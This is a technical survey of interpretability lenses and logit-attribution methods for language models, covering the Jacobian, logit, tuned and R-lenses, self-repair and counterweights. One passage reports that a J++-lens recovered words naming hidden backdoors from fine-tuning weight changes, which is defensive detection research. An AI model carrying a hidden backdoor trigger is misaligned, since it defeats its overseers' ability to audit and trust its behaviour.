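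Plain averaging over target positions also favors effects that stay steady from token to token, such as those of a document's topic, over effects that alternate quickly, as those of grammatical roles might. Ostrow and colleagues propose weighting each target by $e^{-i\omega\tau}$, where $\tau$ is its distance from the source. With $\omega = 0$ this is the ordinary lens, and with $\omega = \pi$ the weights alternate between 1 and −1, which picks out effects that change sign at every token. In their small transformers, changing $\omega$ selected states that rotated at the matching speed. It remains untested whether this method would reveal syntax in a large language model.

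Averaging over ten prompts was enough for the lens to outperform the logit and tuned lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and using up to 1,000 improved it only modestly. Ten prompts would reduce the computation for a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B to about 41,000 backward passes. Taking medians instead of means, restricting the type of text, or leaving out the first few tokens made little difference.

Leaving out early positions when fitting the lens hardly affects Claude, but it can matter much more in other models. The post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* fitted the lens to GPT-2 using all positions, then without the first 16, then without the first 32. In the early layers, the average median rank improved from 8,320 to 1,937 to 408, which was still far worse than the logit lens. Anyone who fits a lens to a new model should therefore check the effect of this choice again.

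### One vector per token

The lens has one vector for each row of $W_U$, so it can show only concepts that are single tokens. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", if both rank highly enough for a reader to notice them. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a question whose answer is "event horizon". The model should first identify a black hole, but the lens shows only "black", at rank 8, which could just as well be part of "black coffee".

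Averaging the vectors for a phrase's tokens loses their order, so "black hole" and "hole black" get the same vector. Gong and colleagues tested how much else it loses, using 500 words that are single tokens in all five of their models. They split each word in two, such as "air" and "port", averaged the two lens vectors, and checked which of the 500 whole-word vectors was most similar to the average. This found the right word between 23% and 67% of the time, depending on the model.

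One can't simply differentiate the probability of a whole phrase either, because the probability of its second token depends on the first, which the model hasn't yet generated. The template lens avoids this problem because it needs only activations from before the phrase. When the model was asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the template vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the Jacobian lens vectors for the first fragments of the two names did not. But the template lens needs a list of words in advance and a few hundred runs of the model for each word.

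Gong and colleagues instead have the model complete the fragments that a lens shows, which produces candidate phrases. They then place each candidate in a fixed text, record the activations at later words, and compare the resulting vector with the original activation. Starting from the Jacobian lens, this method put the correct phrase in the top ten on 36.6% of 2,400 prompts, averaged over the five models, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. Most failures occurred because the method never proposed the correct phrase. When they added it to the candidates, it reached the top ten at least 80% of the time in every model.

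Even with a complete vocabulary, the readout would still be a ranked list. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could all rank highly without showing which is a property of which, or whether the model has connected them yet.

### Large changes, constants and early layers

Derivatives describe the effect of very small changes, but a coordinate swap can be large. For the neuron that computes $\max(0, s - 2)$, raising $s$ from 0 to 3 raises the logit of "8" by 1, but the derivative at $s = 0$ predicts no change. The Jacobian lens may therefore find a useful direction for an intervention but mispredict the size of the effect.

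The lens also omits any constant that the later layers add or subtract, since the derivative of a constant is zero. If the later layers only subtract a fixed amount on every text, as in the earlier example with "the" and "8", the Jacobian is the identity matrix and the lens gives the same error as the logit lens. This error is fairly harmless if the goal is only to find what distinguishes one activation from another.

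In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the readouts are mostly noise. The lens vectors there lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, which leaves less room to tell tokens apart. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether these layers contain little content that the model could put into words, or whether the lens fails to decode such content. Yan and colleagues favor the second explanation. In Qwen3-8B, they found that the errors from replacing the later layers with a linear map and from non-Gaussian activations both grow with distance from the output. The approximation is therefore worst where the readouts are noisiest, but this doesn't show that a better lens would find concepts there.

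In the last few layers, by contrast, the readouts are clear, but Barez and colleagues point out that they collapse towards the model's output and so reveal little about the steps before it. This leaves a band of middle layers where the Jacobian lens can add something to the logit lens.

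## Comparing the three lenses by intervention

Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens on Claude models. The Jacobian lens recovered the most intermediate concepts as a readout and changed the most answers when used for interventions, although it was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. Studies of open models mostly confirm its advantage as a readout. There is less evidence that its directions also work better for interventions, and one study found no difference from the logit lens.

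### Four tests on Claude

The comparison uses the six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. One set contains two-hop questions like the one about the spider. The others contain requests in various languages, arithmetic with several operations, passages that evoke an unnamed concept, first lines of rhyming couplets, and misspelled words. For a couplet, the intermediate concept is the rhyme that the model plans for the end of the second line.

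The Jacobian lens had the highest recovery score on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on the two-hop questions and the passages with an unnamed concept, and large on the other four.

Gurnee and colleagues then erased each lens's vector for the intermediate concept. On the two-hop questions, erasing the Jacobian lens vector changed the output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as erasing the vector from either of the other lenses. At all three model sizes they tried, coordinate swaps along Jacobian lens vectors also produced the answer that fits the new concept substantially more often than swaps along the other lenses' vectors.

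The order reverses for readout agreement. The tuned lens, which is trained on this measure, predicted the model's output best at every depth. The Jacobian lens did worst, with a higher KL divergence than the logit lens through most of the network. Anyone who chose a lens by readout agreement would therefore have picked the tuned lens, even though the Jacobian lens's vectors changed the most answers.

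### From spider to ant

Whether swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer from "8" to "6" depends on how closely the lens vectors match the directions the model uses.

Suppose the model stores "spider" and "ant" along two perpendicular directions, and the activation contains 3 units of "spider" and no "ant". Each lens vector has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the model's direction for the same concept, and the rest of the vector lies in a direction that later layers ignore. The activation's coordinate on the "spider" lens vector is then 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. Swapping moves these 2.7 units to the "ant" lens vector, which changes the activation by 2.7 × 0.9 = 2.43 units along each of the model's two directions. "Spider" falls to 0.57 and "ant" rises to 2.43, so a later layer that computes the number of legs would receive mostly "ant" as input.

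With a cosine similarity of 0.5, the same swap moves only 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 units. This leaves 2.25 units of "spider" and 0.75 of "ant", so the answer probably stays "8". A swap moves a share of the concept equal to the square of the cosine similarity, so a vector can be accurate enough to put "spider" at the top of a word list but too inaccurate for the swap to change the answer.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the similarity between the Jacobian and logit lens vectors for the same token rises from near zero at about layer 38 to around 0.7 at about layer 58, with layers numbered on a scale from 0 to 100. If the Jacobian lens vectors were exactly right, logit lens vectors with a similarity of 0.7 to them would move only about half of the concept. This may explain part of the difference between the lenses.

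On 50 two-hop prompts, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the original concept with a random one from the same category, such as one animal with another. Swapping along Jacobian lens vectors made the answer that fits the new concept rank first on 54% of prompts for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With only 50 prompts, each rate has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so Haiku's lower rate could be due to chance. On a larger set of 90 prompts, the rate was 60%.

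Swaps failed more often in a broader test with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. At normal strength, 76 of 192 swaps put the fitting answer first, compared with 101 at double strength. In the example above, doubling the strength at a similarity of 0.7 would move 98% of the concept instead of 49%, but it would also double the unwanted change in other directions. Swaps were more likely to succeed when the activation aligned well with the original concept's lens vector before the swap.

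### Why the tuned lens passed an earlier test

Belrose and colleagues found that the directions with the most influence on the tuned lens also strongly influenced the model. Gurnee and colleagues tested different directions, which may be why their results seem to contradict this. Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions that change the lens's readout most, whichever tokens those changes affect, while Gurnee and colleagues used the lens's vector for one token, the name of the intermediate concept.

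Suppose an activation's first coordinate is high when the model represents a spider, and its second is high when the model is about to write the word "spider". A translator trained to predict the output might map the first coordinate to the logit of "8" and the second to the logit of "spider". On the spider prompt, the activation is (3, 0). Erasing the first coordinate changes both the readout and the model's answer, so the lens passes Belrose and colleagues' test. But erasing the lens's vector for "spider", (0, 1), changes nothing, because the model represents the spider along (1, 0), which is the lens's vector for "8".

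The separation can't be this complete in practice, because erasing tuned lens vectors had an effect roughly as large as erasing logit lens vectors. The tuned lens does no worse here even though it recovers far fewer intermediates. One likely reason is that its bias term changes the word list but isn't part of any token's vector. The bias can push "spider" down the list without making the "spider" vector less useful for an intervention.

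If this explanation is right, then at layers where the tuned lens skips to "8", erasing the lens's vector for "8" should affect the answer more than erasing its vector for "spider". Gurnee and colleagues erased only the intermediates' vectors. Later studies have mostly compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens alone, so the evidence that the tuned lens does poorly on interventions comes largely from these experiments with Claude.

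### How much the definition guarantees

The Jacobian lens chooses directions by their average effect on the output, so crediting the lens because changing those directions affects the output may seem circular. Gurnee and colleagues concede that we should expect its readouts to be somewhat related to the model's output "by construction".

The guarantee is quite specific. Ignoring normalization, the lens vector $v_t$ is the average gradient of token $t$'s logit. A small change $\delta$ to the activation therefore changes that logit by

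$$\Delta z_t \approx v_t \cdot \delta$$

on average over the texts and positions used to fit the lens. For a change of a given length, this is largest when $\delta$ points along $v_t$. So adding a little of the Jacobian lens vector for "ant" has to raise the logit of "ant" at least as much, on average, as adding the same amount of any other lens's vector.

Some experiments come close to testing this. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, and the model said "Soccer". After they swapped in the vector for "Rugby", it said "Rugby". The Jacobian lens would have a built-in advantage in a comparison of this kind.

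The spider prompt is a fairer test because the model has to output "6" rather than "ant". The definition guarantees an effect on "6" only to the extent that the vectors for the two tokens overlap. The definition also explains little of the KL divergence after erasing "spider", because "spider" was never a likely output. If its probability fell from 0.1% to 0.01%, this would contribute only about 0.002 nats.

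Part of the objection still holds. According to Ostrow and colleagues, the Jacobian lens favors directions that later layers amplify. Erasing one of its vectors may therefore change the output more than erasing another lens's vector, regardless of the concept. In Qwen3-14B, after the first five directions, the directions along which activations vary most produced responses as large as the Jacobian lens's main directions did. So a large response is weak evidence that a direction represents a concept. Erasing the Jacobian lens vectors of unrelated tokens, adjusted to change the activation by the same amount, could show how much of the twofold difference comes from amplification.

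That adjustment matters for the main comparison too. Erasing a vector removes the activation's component along it, and this component may be longer for one lens than for another. For small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so a component 1.4 times as long would roughly double it. Gurnee and colleagues match the size of their interventions in several other experiments, but they don't describe doing so in this one.

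A longer component may be a fair advantage, because a vector closer to the model's "spider" direction should remove more of the activation on a prompt about spiders. But the component would also be longer if the vector overlapped with something present in every activation, such as an outlier coordinate. Measuring the component's length on prompts unrelated to spiders would distinguish the two explanations. Swaps are less vulnerable to this problem, so their results are better evidence for the Jacobian lens than the twofold difference in KL divergence.

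### Could the vector contain the answer?

Overlap between the vectors for "ant" and "6" could still explain a successful swap. The timing control described earlier counts against this, because swapping the intermediate took effect before swapping the answer did. Gurnee and colleagues made this comparison on successful swaps in Sonnet 4.5, so it shows only how successful swaps worked on average in one model.

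In another of their experiments, the prompt gives the model a history of choices between A and B that ends in A, then tells it that the last outcome made it either happy or sad. The model should repeat A if happy and switch to B if sad. The lens shows words such as "repeat" or "switch" accordingly, and exchanging the two groups of vectors flips the model's choice in both directions. This result is harder to explain by overlap, because vectors averaged over ordinary text can't encode that "switch" means "B" in this particular prompt.

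Intermediate results also appear in the right order. On the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the Jacobian lens ranks 21 first in Opus 4.5, then 42 about eight layers later on the 0-to-100 scale, and 49 only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether these depths matter causally using activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another, and found that the same depths were important. We would not expect this order, or the patching results to match it, if the lens had simply found the answer mixed into every vector.

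### Replications on open models

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* contains the best-known replication and reports that the core findings held on Qwen 3.6 27B. Both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens worked, and the Jacobian lens worked better. This is useful evidence because Qwen comes from a company other than Anthropic, although the reviewers worked from an advance draft from Anthropic.

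*The Jacobian lens*, a web page with an in-browser demonstration, applies Gurnee and colleagues' six prompt sets to the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B. The table gives the same kind of recovery score, with a maximum of 1.

| Prompt set | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | 0.781 | 0.432 |
| Order of operations | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| Two-hop questions | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Other languages | 0.484 | 0.265 |
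| Unnamed concepts | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Rhyming couplets | 0.039 | 0.031 |

The Jacobian lens performs better on all six sets, but neither lens recovers much on the last two. A model this small may not plan rhymes, which would leave nothing to recover. The page includes no interventions.

*JLence*, a reproduction on two Qwen and two Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, does include them. Its readout example uses a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In Gemma-2-9b, "Paris" reaches the top of the Jacobian lens's list by layer 25 but doesn't reach the top of the logit lens's list until layer 31. This is weaker evidence of two-hop reasoning than it looks, because the tower is itself in Paris and the model could associate the two without first identifying France as the country. "France" also appears near the top, which is more informative.

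In *JLence*, swapping "France" for "China" changed answers about the capital, language, continent and currency, much as it changed the first three in Claude. In Gemma-2-9b, the same swap also changed answers about Germany. "Berlin" had a probability of 58% before the swap, and "Beijing" had 72% after it. Answers about Germany did not change in Qwen2.5-7B. The vectors for European countries probably overlap in Gemma, so an activation that represents Germany has a sizable coordinate along "France", which the swap transfers to "China". A successful swap in Gemma therefore shows only that the vector represents something like "European country", though a researcher who tested only France would conclude that it was specific to France.

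*JLence* also failed to reproduce the finding that swaps affect some tasks and spare others. Swapping Spanish for French made Gemma-2-9b name the wrong language, as in Claude, but Gemma also continued the passage in French. In another test, removing 40 directions chosen with the Jacobian lens lowered performance on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, compared with 31.8% for a random subspace of the same size. *JLence* attributes these failures to the models' size. They could also come from differences in procedure, since Gurnee and colleagues chose which directions to erase separately at each token position, while this test removed a fixed set.

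### Readable in one model, usable in another

*Silent Dissent* compared readouts on a larger scale and fixed its layers and hypotheses before collecting the test data. Four open models answered two-hop questions, then saw three scripted agents agree on a wrong answer. For the models that gave in, the study checked whether each lens still showed the entity linking the two hops of the original question. It used the measure described earlier, the top-100 hit rate minus that of a control entity.

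The Jacobian lens scored 0.85 on Qwen3.5-4B, 0.22 on Qwen3.6-27B and 0.24 on Gemma-4-E4B, while the logit lens scored at most 0.06 on all three. On Llama-3.1-8B, the Jacobian lens scored only 0.03. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, the researchers chose layers where the Jacobian lens did better on separate development questions, so part of its lead there is expected, but this doesn't apply to Gemma.

The size of the Jacobian lens's lead depends heavily on the cutoff at 100. Without it, the logit lens ranked the original entity above the control about as clearly as the Jacobian lens did in Qwen3.6-27B, and slightly more clearly in Gemma. Both readouts contained the entity, but the Jacobian lens ranked it high enough for someone reading a list to find it.

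In an exploratory follow-up, adding the Jacobian lens vector for the original entity to the activations restored the original answers in the two Qwen models but not in Gemma. The entity was about as readable in Gemma as in Qwen3.6-27B, so even if a lens works well as a readout on a model, its vectors won't necessarily change that model's answers.

### The failed replication on GPT-2

An informal attempt to replicate the Jacobian lens's advantage on GPT-2 failed. Across 60 prompts, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium.

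This result is consistent with the findings on Claude, where the Jacobian lens also scores below the logit lens on next-token agreement. The attempt included no prompts with known intermediates and no interventions. The attempt's other test counts more against the Jacobian lens. It measured the probability that each lens gives to the next five tokens, and a lens that averages over later positions should do well on this. In GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens did worse on all five, by 8 to 9 nats.

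A coding mistake is an unlikely cause. With the identity matrix in place of the Jacobian, the code reproduced the logit lens exactly, and its derivatives matched numerical estimates. Fitting the lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 changed almost nothing. Leaving out the start of each sequence helped in the early layers, but the lens still lost at every layer.

GPT-2 may suit the logit lens unusually well, partly because it uses the same matrix for input and output. Small size alone doesn't seem to prevent the Jacobian lens from recovering intermediates, given the results on Qwen3.5-0.8B. How often each lens matches the model's top token also varies between models. In *JLence*, the logit lens does about as well as the Jacobian lens in the middle of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but at layer 19 of the 7B version the Jacobian lens matches the top token 10.7% of the time and the logit lens 2.7%. The most useful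 follow-up on GPT-2 would be to swap intermediates on questions it can answer.

### Equal results in Minerva-7B

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* most directly tests whether better readouts lead to better interventions. It plants falsehoods in questions to Minerva-7B, such as asking for the population of London while calling it the capital of France. The model gave 29 wrong answers that the study could check with a lens. The Jacobian lens ranked the true entity among the top ten tokens in 25 of these cases, and the logit lens did so in 21.

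Here too the difference depends on the cutoff. In the four cases that the logit lens missed, the true entity was at rank 8 or 9 under the Jacobian lens and between 17 and 21 under the logit lens. If the study had counted the top 25 tokens, the logit lens would have found the entity in all four cases, and the Jacobian lens would still have found it in 25.

On the 25 prompts where the Jacobian lens had found the truth, the study then erased the vector for the false entity and let the model answer again. The true entity's name appeared in 13 of the new answers with Jacobian lens vectors and in 12 with logit lens vectors. Nine answers were identical under the two lenses. By this measure, the extra work of fitting the Jacobian lens made little difference to the intervention.

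Human annotators, who applied a stricter standard, judged that the Jacobian lens version corrected 11 of the 25 answers and made three worse. Erasing a random direction corrected none, but this control is weak. The random vector had the same length as the lens vector, but only a vector's direction affects how much of the activation is erased. Erasing the vector for the true entity is a better control because that entity is also active. Doing so changed 12 outputs, compared with 22 for the false entity, and corrected none.

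Barez and colleagues write that usefulness for interventions is "largely absent" from the logit lens and tuned lens. The Minerva result shows that this is too strong for the logit lens, but it doesn't rule out that the Jacobian lens is better for some interventions. The study erased vectors only between 61% and 94% of the model's depth. In Claude, the Jacobian and logit lens vectors point in similar directions at such depths, so we should expect similar effects. The study didn't test earlier layers, where the vectors differ more and the Jacobian lens might do better. The prompt also stated the falsehood, whereas the model has to compute "spider" itself. And with 25 prompts, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

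### Changing the backward pass

Blank and colleagues (2026), in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, introduced a variant of the Jacobian lens that replaces the exact derivatives. They suspected that errors build up as backpropagation passes through many layers, which would make the Jacobian lens least accurate in the early ones. The R-lens therefore treats the divisor in each normalization step and part of the nonlinear function in each MLP block as constants.

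The R-lens also changes how backpropagation handles products. Suppose an MLP block multiplies two numbers, 3 and 2, that both depend on the activation. The product's derivative is 2 with respect to the first number and 3 with respect to the second. Multiplying each number by its derivative and adding the results gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12, twice the actual product of 6. The R-lens halves both contributions so that they add up to 6.

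In most of the models that Blank and colleagues tested, the R-lens recovered more intermediate concepts, and its advantage grew with model size. The smallest models showed no improvement. When a question asked for the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the Jacobian lens first showed it there at layer 14. Gurnee and colleagues had left open whether early layers contain readable concepts that the Jacobian lens misses, and these results suggest that they contain some.

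Blank and colleagues also erased the intermediate's vector on 30 two-hop questions and measured how much the model's accuracy fell. On nearly all models, erasing R-lens vectors lowered accuracy much more than erasing Jacobian or logit lens vectors. The exceptions were two smaller models when the erasure covered only the first half of the layers. Others can repeat the comparison using the matched lenses for eight models in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*.

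This result weakens the circularity objection. The R-lens deliberately departs from the true average derivatives of the output, yet its vectors have larger effects than the Jacobian lens vectors. If Jacobian lens vectors had large effects only because they are those derivatives, the R-lens should have smaller effects. The objection still has some force because the R-lens also chooses directions by tracing influence back from the output. The experiment is also small, with no reported control for the size of the change, and it measures only whether answers became wrong. A swap that produces a particular new answer would be stronger evidence.

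*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens, which combines a similar backward pass with separate average Jacobians for eight clusters of activations. It weights these averages so that the lens shows known intermediate concepts on a set of training tasks. When used to decode weight changes in models with hidden backdoors, the J++-lens ranked words naming the backdoor higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings. The ordinary Jacobian lens usually improved the ranking within individual layers, but rarely after combining all layers, because it favored the same unrelated words in many layers. Both Jacobian-based lenses gave mixed results on differences between activations.

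The J++-lens is fitted to show known intermediates, so a high recovery score on similar tasks would no longer be independent evidence that it reads the model well. Coordinate swaps would still be a fair test, because the fitting doesn't reward the lens for changing answers.

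## Splitting activations and components by their contribution to logits

A lens projects a whole activation into logit space. Researchers also split a token's final logit into the amounts that individual components add to it, or split activations into directions ranked by their influence on the logits. Splitting a logit by component is exact, apart from a complication with normalization. But removing a component that adds a lot to a logit may make little difference to the answer, because the outputs of other components also change.

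### Direct logit attribution

The final residual stream is a sum, so one can split it into components: the embedding and the layers or, more finely, single neurons and attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. If $c_i$ is what component $i$ adds, the logits are

$$z = \frac{1}{s}\,W_U h_L = \sum_i \frac{1}{s}\,W_U c_i$$

where $s$ is the root mean square of the final vector's entries, by which normalization divides. (Normalization also multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant, which one can fold into $W_U$.) Direct logit attribution takes each term of the sum as that component's contribution. Since $s$ depends on all the components together, the contributions are independent of one another only if one holds $s$ at its value from the original run, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, do.

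Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, which give the logits of "8" and "6", and three components write to it. The final vector is (7, 1), so $s$ is 5.

| Component | Adds | Logit of "8" | Logit of "6" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | (5, 1) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Middle MLP | (4, −1) | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| Late MLP | (−2, 1) | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Sum | (7, 1) | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

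By this account, the attention head supplies 0.8 of the 1.2 by which the model prefers "8".

This 0.8 is the head's direct effect, the amount the difference falls (from 1.2 to 0.4) if we remove the head and hold everything else fixed, including $s$. The total effect is the change when later components can change in response. Suppose the late MLP writes (−2, 1) only when the head is present. Removing the head then removes the MLP's output too, which leaves (4, −1) and a difference of 1.0, with $s$ still at 5. The head's total effect is therefore only 0.2, a quarter of its direct effect.

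*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compares attribution with an intervention on GPT-2, using prompts where one year must be later than another. Attribution multiplies the outputs of selected neurons by $W_U$, while the intervention replaces what those neurons send directly to the logits. The two methods give essentially the same results except in magnitude, which confirms that attribution measures direct effects well. However, the intervention leaves out effects that pass through later layers.

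The agreement is weaker for total effects. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how DeepMind's Chinchilla model answers multiple-choice questions. Among the 45 components with the highest direct effect, the total effect tracked the direct effect "only somewhat". The top two had much lower total effects, while one head had a large total effect, mostly because it influenced later heads that write the correct letter. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found a median ratio of direct to total effect of 0.77 among components that have a direct effect, but the ratio reached 12.2 for one component that a gradient-based search had missed. Attribution is therefore a reasonable guide to a typical component's total effect, but it can be far off for a particular component.

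### Compensation by later layers

McGrath and colleagues tested a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. On most prompts and at most layers, removing a component did less damage than its direct effect suggested. The damage should have been at least as large, since later layers also lose any input they would have taken from the component.

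They traced the discrepancy by ablating one layer and recalculating every other layer's direct contribution. When they replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its output on other prompts, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the top token's logit. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which lowered the top token's logit in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. These changes were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

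Backup and erasure by later layers can produce the same measurements but have different implications for attribution. If layer 20 takes over only when layer 18 is disabled, then layer 18 did supply the logit in the original run, and its direct effect describes that run fairly. If a late MLP was already subtracting most of what layer 18 wrote, that part never reached the output, so layer 18's direct effect overstates its role.

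Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the compensation for single attention heads on ordinary text. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Applied to the logit difference in the example, this gives −0.2 − (−0.8) = 0.6, exactly the amount that the late MLP stops subtracting.

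Self-repair appeared in many late heads of every model family tested, but no simple rule for its size emerged. For the same head, it varied greatly from one token to the next. Removing a head that had been promoting the correct token sometimes even raised that token's logit. For some heads, direct effect and the change after ablation showed no clear correlation, so one can't get a head's total effect by multiplying its attribution by a fixed factor such as 0.3.

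Normalization contributes to self-repair even if no later component changes its output. In the example, suppose the late MLP keeps writing (−2, 1) after we remove the head. The final vector is then (2, 0), and $s$ falls from 5 to 1.41. Dividing by the smaller $s$ gives a difference of 1.41 in favor of "8", which is larger than before. Using only two coordinates exaggerates the effect, but it also occurs in real models. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on about 91% of those tokens with resampling and on all of them with zero ablation.

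They estimate that normalization alone makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this as a rough indication, and it may be too high. They limited the share for each token to between 0 and 100%, so cases where normalization made the damage worse count as zero.

The rest of the compensation for an ablated head comes from later heads and MLP neurons. In Llama-7B, a single one of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer often made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect. The neurons involved varied by prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

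### A head that gets credit for nothing

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) reports a clear case of erasure in a four-layer transformer. A head in the first layer writes to the residual stream, and six of the eight heads in the third layer together remove about 91% of that head's output by writing roughly the opposite.

To check that the later heads were responding to the first head, the researchers hid the first head's output from them but left it in the residual stream. After the third attention layer, 91% of that output remained, compared with 12% in a normal run. The contributions that attribution assigns to the first head and to the later heads that erase its output tend to cancel. Across many predictions, the later heads removed about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution to the logit difference between the model's top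 two tokens.

They then looked for tokens whose unembedding rows align with the first head's output and wrote prompts where the model predicts those tokens. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". Attribution indicates that the first head promotes "bottom" over "top". But when they gave this head unrelated text, its attribution stayed about the same, while the same change greatly altered the attribution of other high-scoring heads. The first head's output therefore didn't depend on the cupboard or the word "top".

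This alone wouldn't rule out a constant push toward "bottom" that happens to help on this prompt. The erasure suggests that later heads cancel most of that push. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over prompts with different correct answers, since a constant push helps one answer as often as it hurts another. Averaging wouldn't correct the attribution of a head that responds to the prompt but whose output later layers erase. Janiak and colleagues found the problem in one head of one small model, so it isn't clear how common such extreme cases are.

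### Backups and counterweights

The best-documented backups are in GPT-2 small, on prompts like the earlier one about Mary and John. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three heads that copy the correct name to the output. The correct name's lead over the other name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding those eight at their original outputs reduced the lead by a further 0.57 logits, so the change in their outputs was helping to preserve the answer.

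Gong and colleagues also tested how well different methods find the backups among 141 candidate heads. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a backup above a non-backup head, where 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Their own method, which measures how much more ablating a head matters once the three main heads are removed, scored 0.941. Comparing each head's direct logit attribution before and after the removal scored 0.971, but this somewhat overstates how well attribution works, because researchers originally identified the backups in much the same way. Attribution can still find backups if researchers repeat it after an intervention, but they have to know in advance which two names to compare.

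The most recent test casts doubt on whether "repair" is the right word. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four models whether statements were true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons' activations step by step from their values on one statement to their values on its partner, and measured how much other directions contributed at each step.

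The contributions changed along roughly straight lines, whereas the contribution of a backup that switches on when it detects a loss should stay flat and then rise at some point. Of the 81 directions that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. For 52 of these, support for the correct verdict grew as the main signal weakened. Lines fitted at three steps predicted the steps in between with a typical error of 9% of the direction's range. Ahmad and colleagues call such directions counterweights. The late MLP in the example is a counterweight because it always subtracts in proportion to what the head writes. Removing the head leaves it with nothing to subtract, so no part of the model needs to detect any damage.

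This explains these 52 directions well, but it may not cover all self-repair. The experiments involve one kind of question, and Ahmad and colleagues selected directions whose projections onto the vocabulary contain words about truth or falsity. They also attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to normalization. This may not contradict the earlier estimate of 30%, which is a share of the head's direct effect rather than of the compensation. Their intervention also replaces an activation with its value on a nearly identical statement, which may not shrink the residual stream, whereas a value from unrelated text often does.

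Many of the directions selected for clear words such as "true", "lie" or "wrong" had no effect on the verdict in the intact models or worked against it. One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B lowered the correct verdict's lead by 5.7, but raised it by 8.7 once the main signal was strongly reversed. A researcher who chose neurons by their words alone would therefore often pick ones whose removal leaves the answer unchanged or strengthens it.

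### Principal components weighted by the output

Attribution divides a logit among components that the architecture already defines. To find directions within an activation, researchers often use principal component analysis (PCA), which identifies perpendicular directions in order of the variance they explain. These directions are the eigenvectors of the activations' covariance matrix $C$. PCA does not account for what later layers do with each direction.

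One can instead multiply every activation by $W_U$ first and find the principal components of the resulting logits. These are the eigenvectors of

$$W_U\, C\, W_U^\top$$

For GPT-2 small, this matrix would have 50,257 rows and columns. But the matrix $M^{1/2} C M^{1/2}$, where $M = W_U^\top W_U$, has the same nonzero eigenvalues and only 768 rows and columns.

In the earlier example, activations had a variance of 9 along one direction and 1 along another. Suppose the two are uncorrelated, and the unembedding multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 2 and sends them to perpendicular directions in logit space. Their variances in logit space are then 0.09 and 4. Ordinary PCA ranks the first direction highest, with 90% of the variance, while the output-weighted version ranks the second highest, with 98%. Using this weighting at a middle layer requires the same assumption as the logit lens.

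Multiplying by $W_U$ also counts every token equally, including those that the model would never produce. (Variance in logit space can mislead for this reason, among others.) As with the Aitchison similarity, one can correct for this by weighting tokens by the model's own probabilities $p$. For a small change $\delta$ to the final normalized vector,

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top W_U^\top F\, W_U\, \delta, \qquad F = \text{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top$$

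Subtracting $p\,p^\top$ removes any shift that all the logits share. Gong and colleagues used this weighting to measure how much an ablation changes the output. It raised their score for finding the backup heads from 0.905 with unweighted logits to 0.941, but most of the gain over other methods came from comparing the model before and after the ablation.

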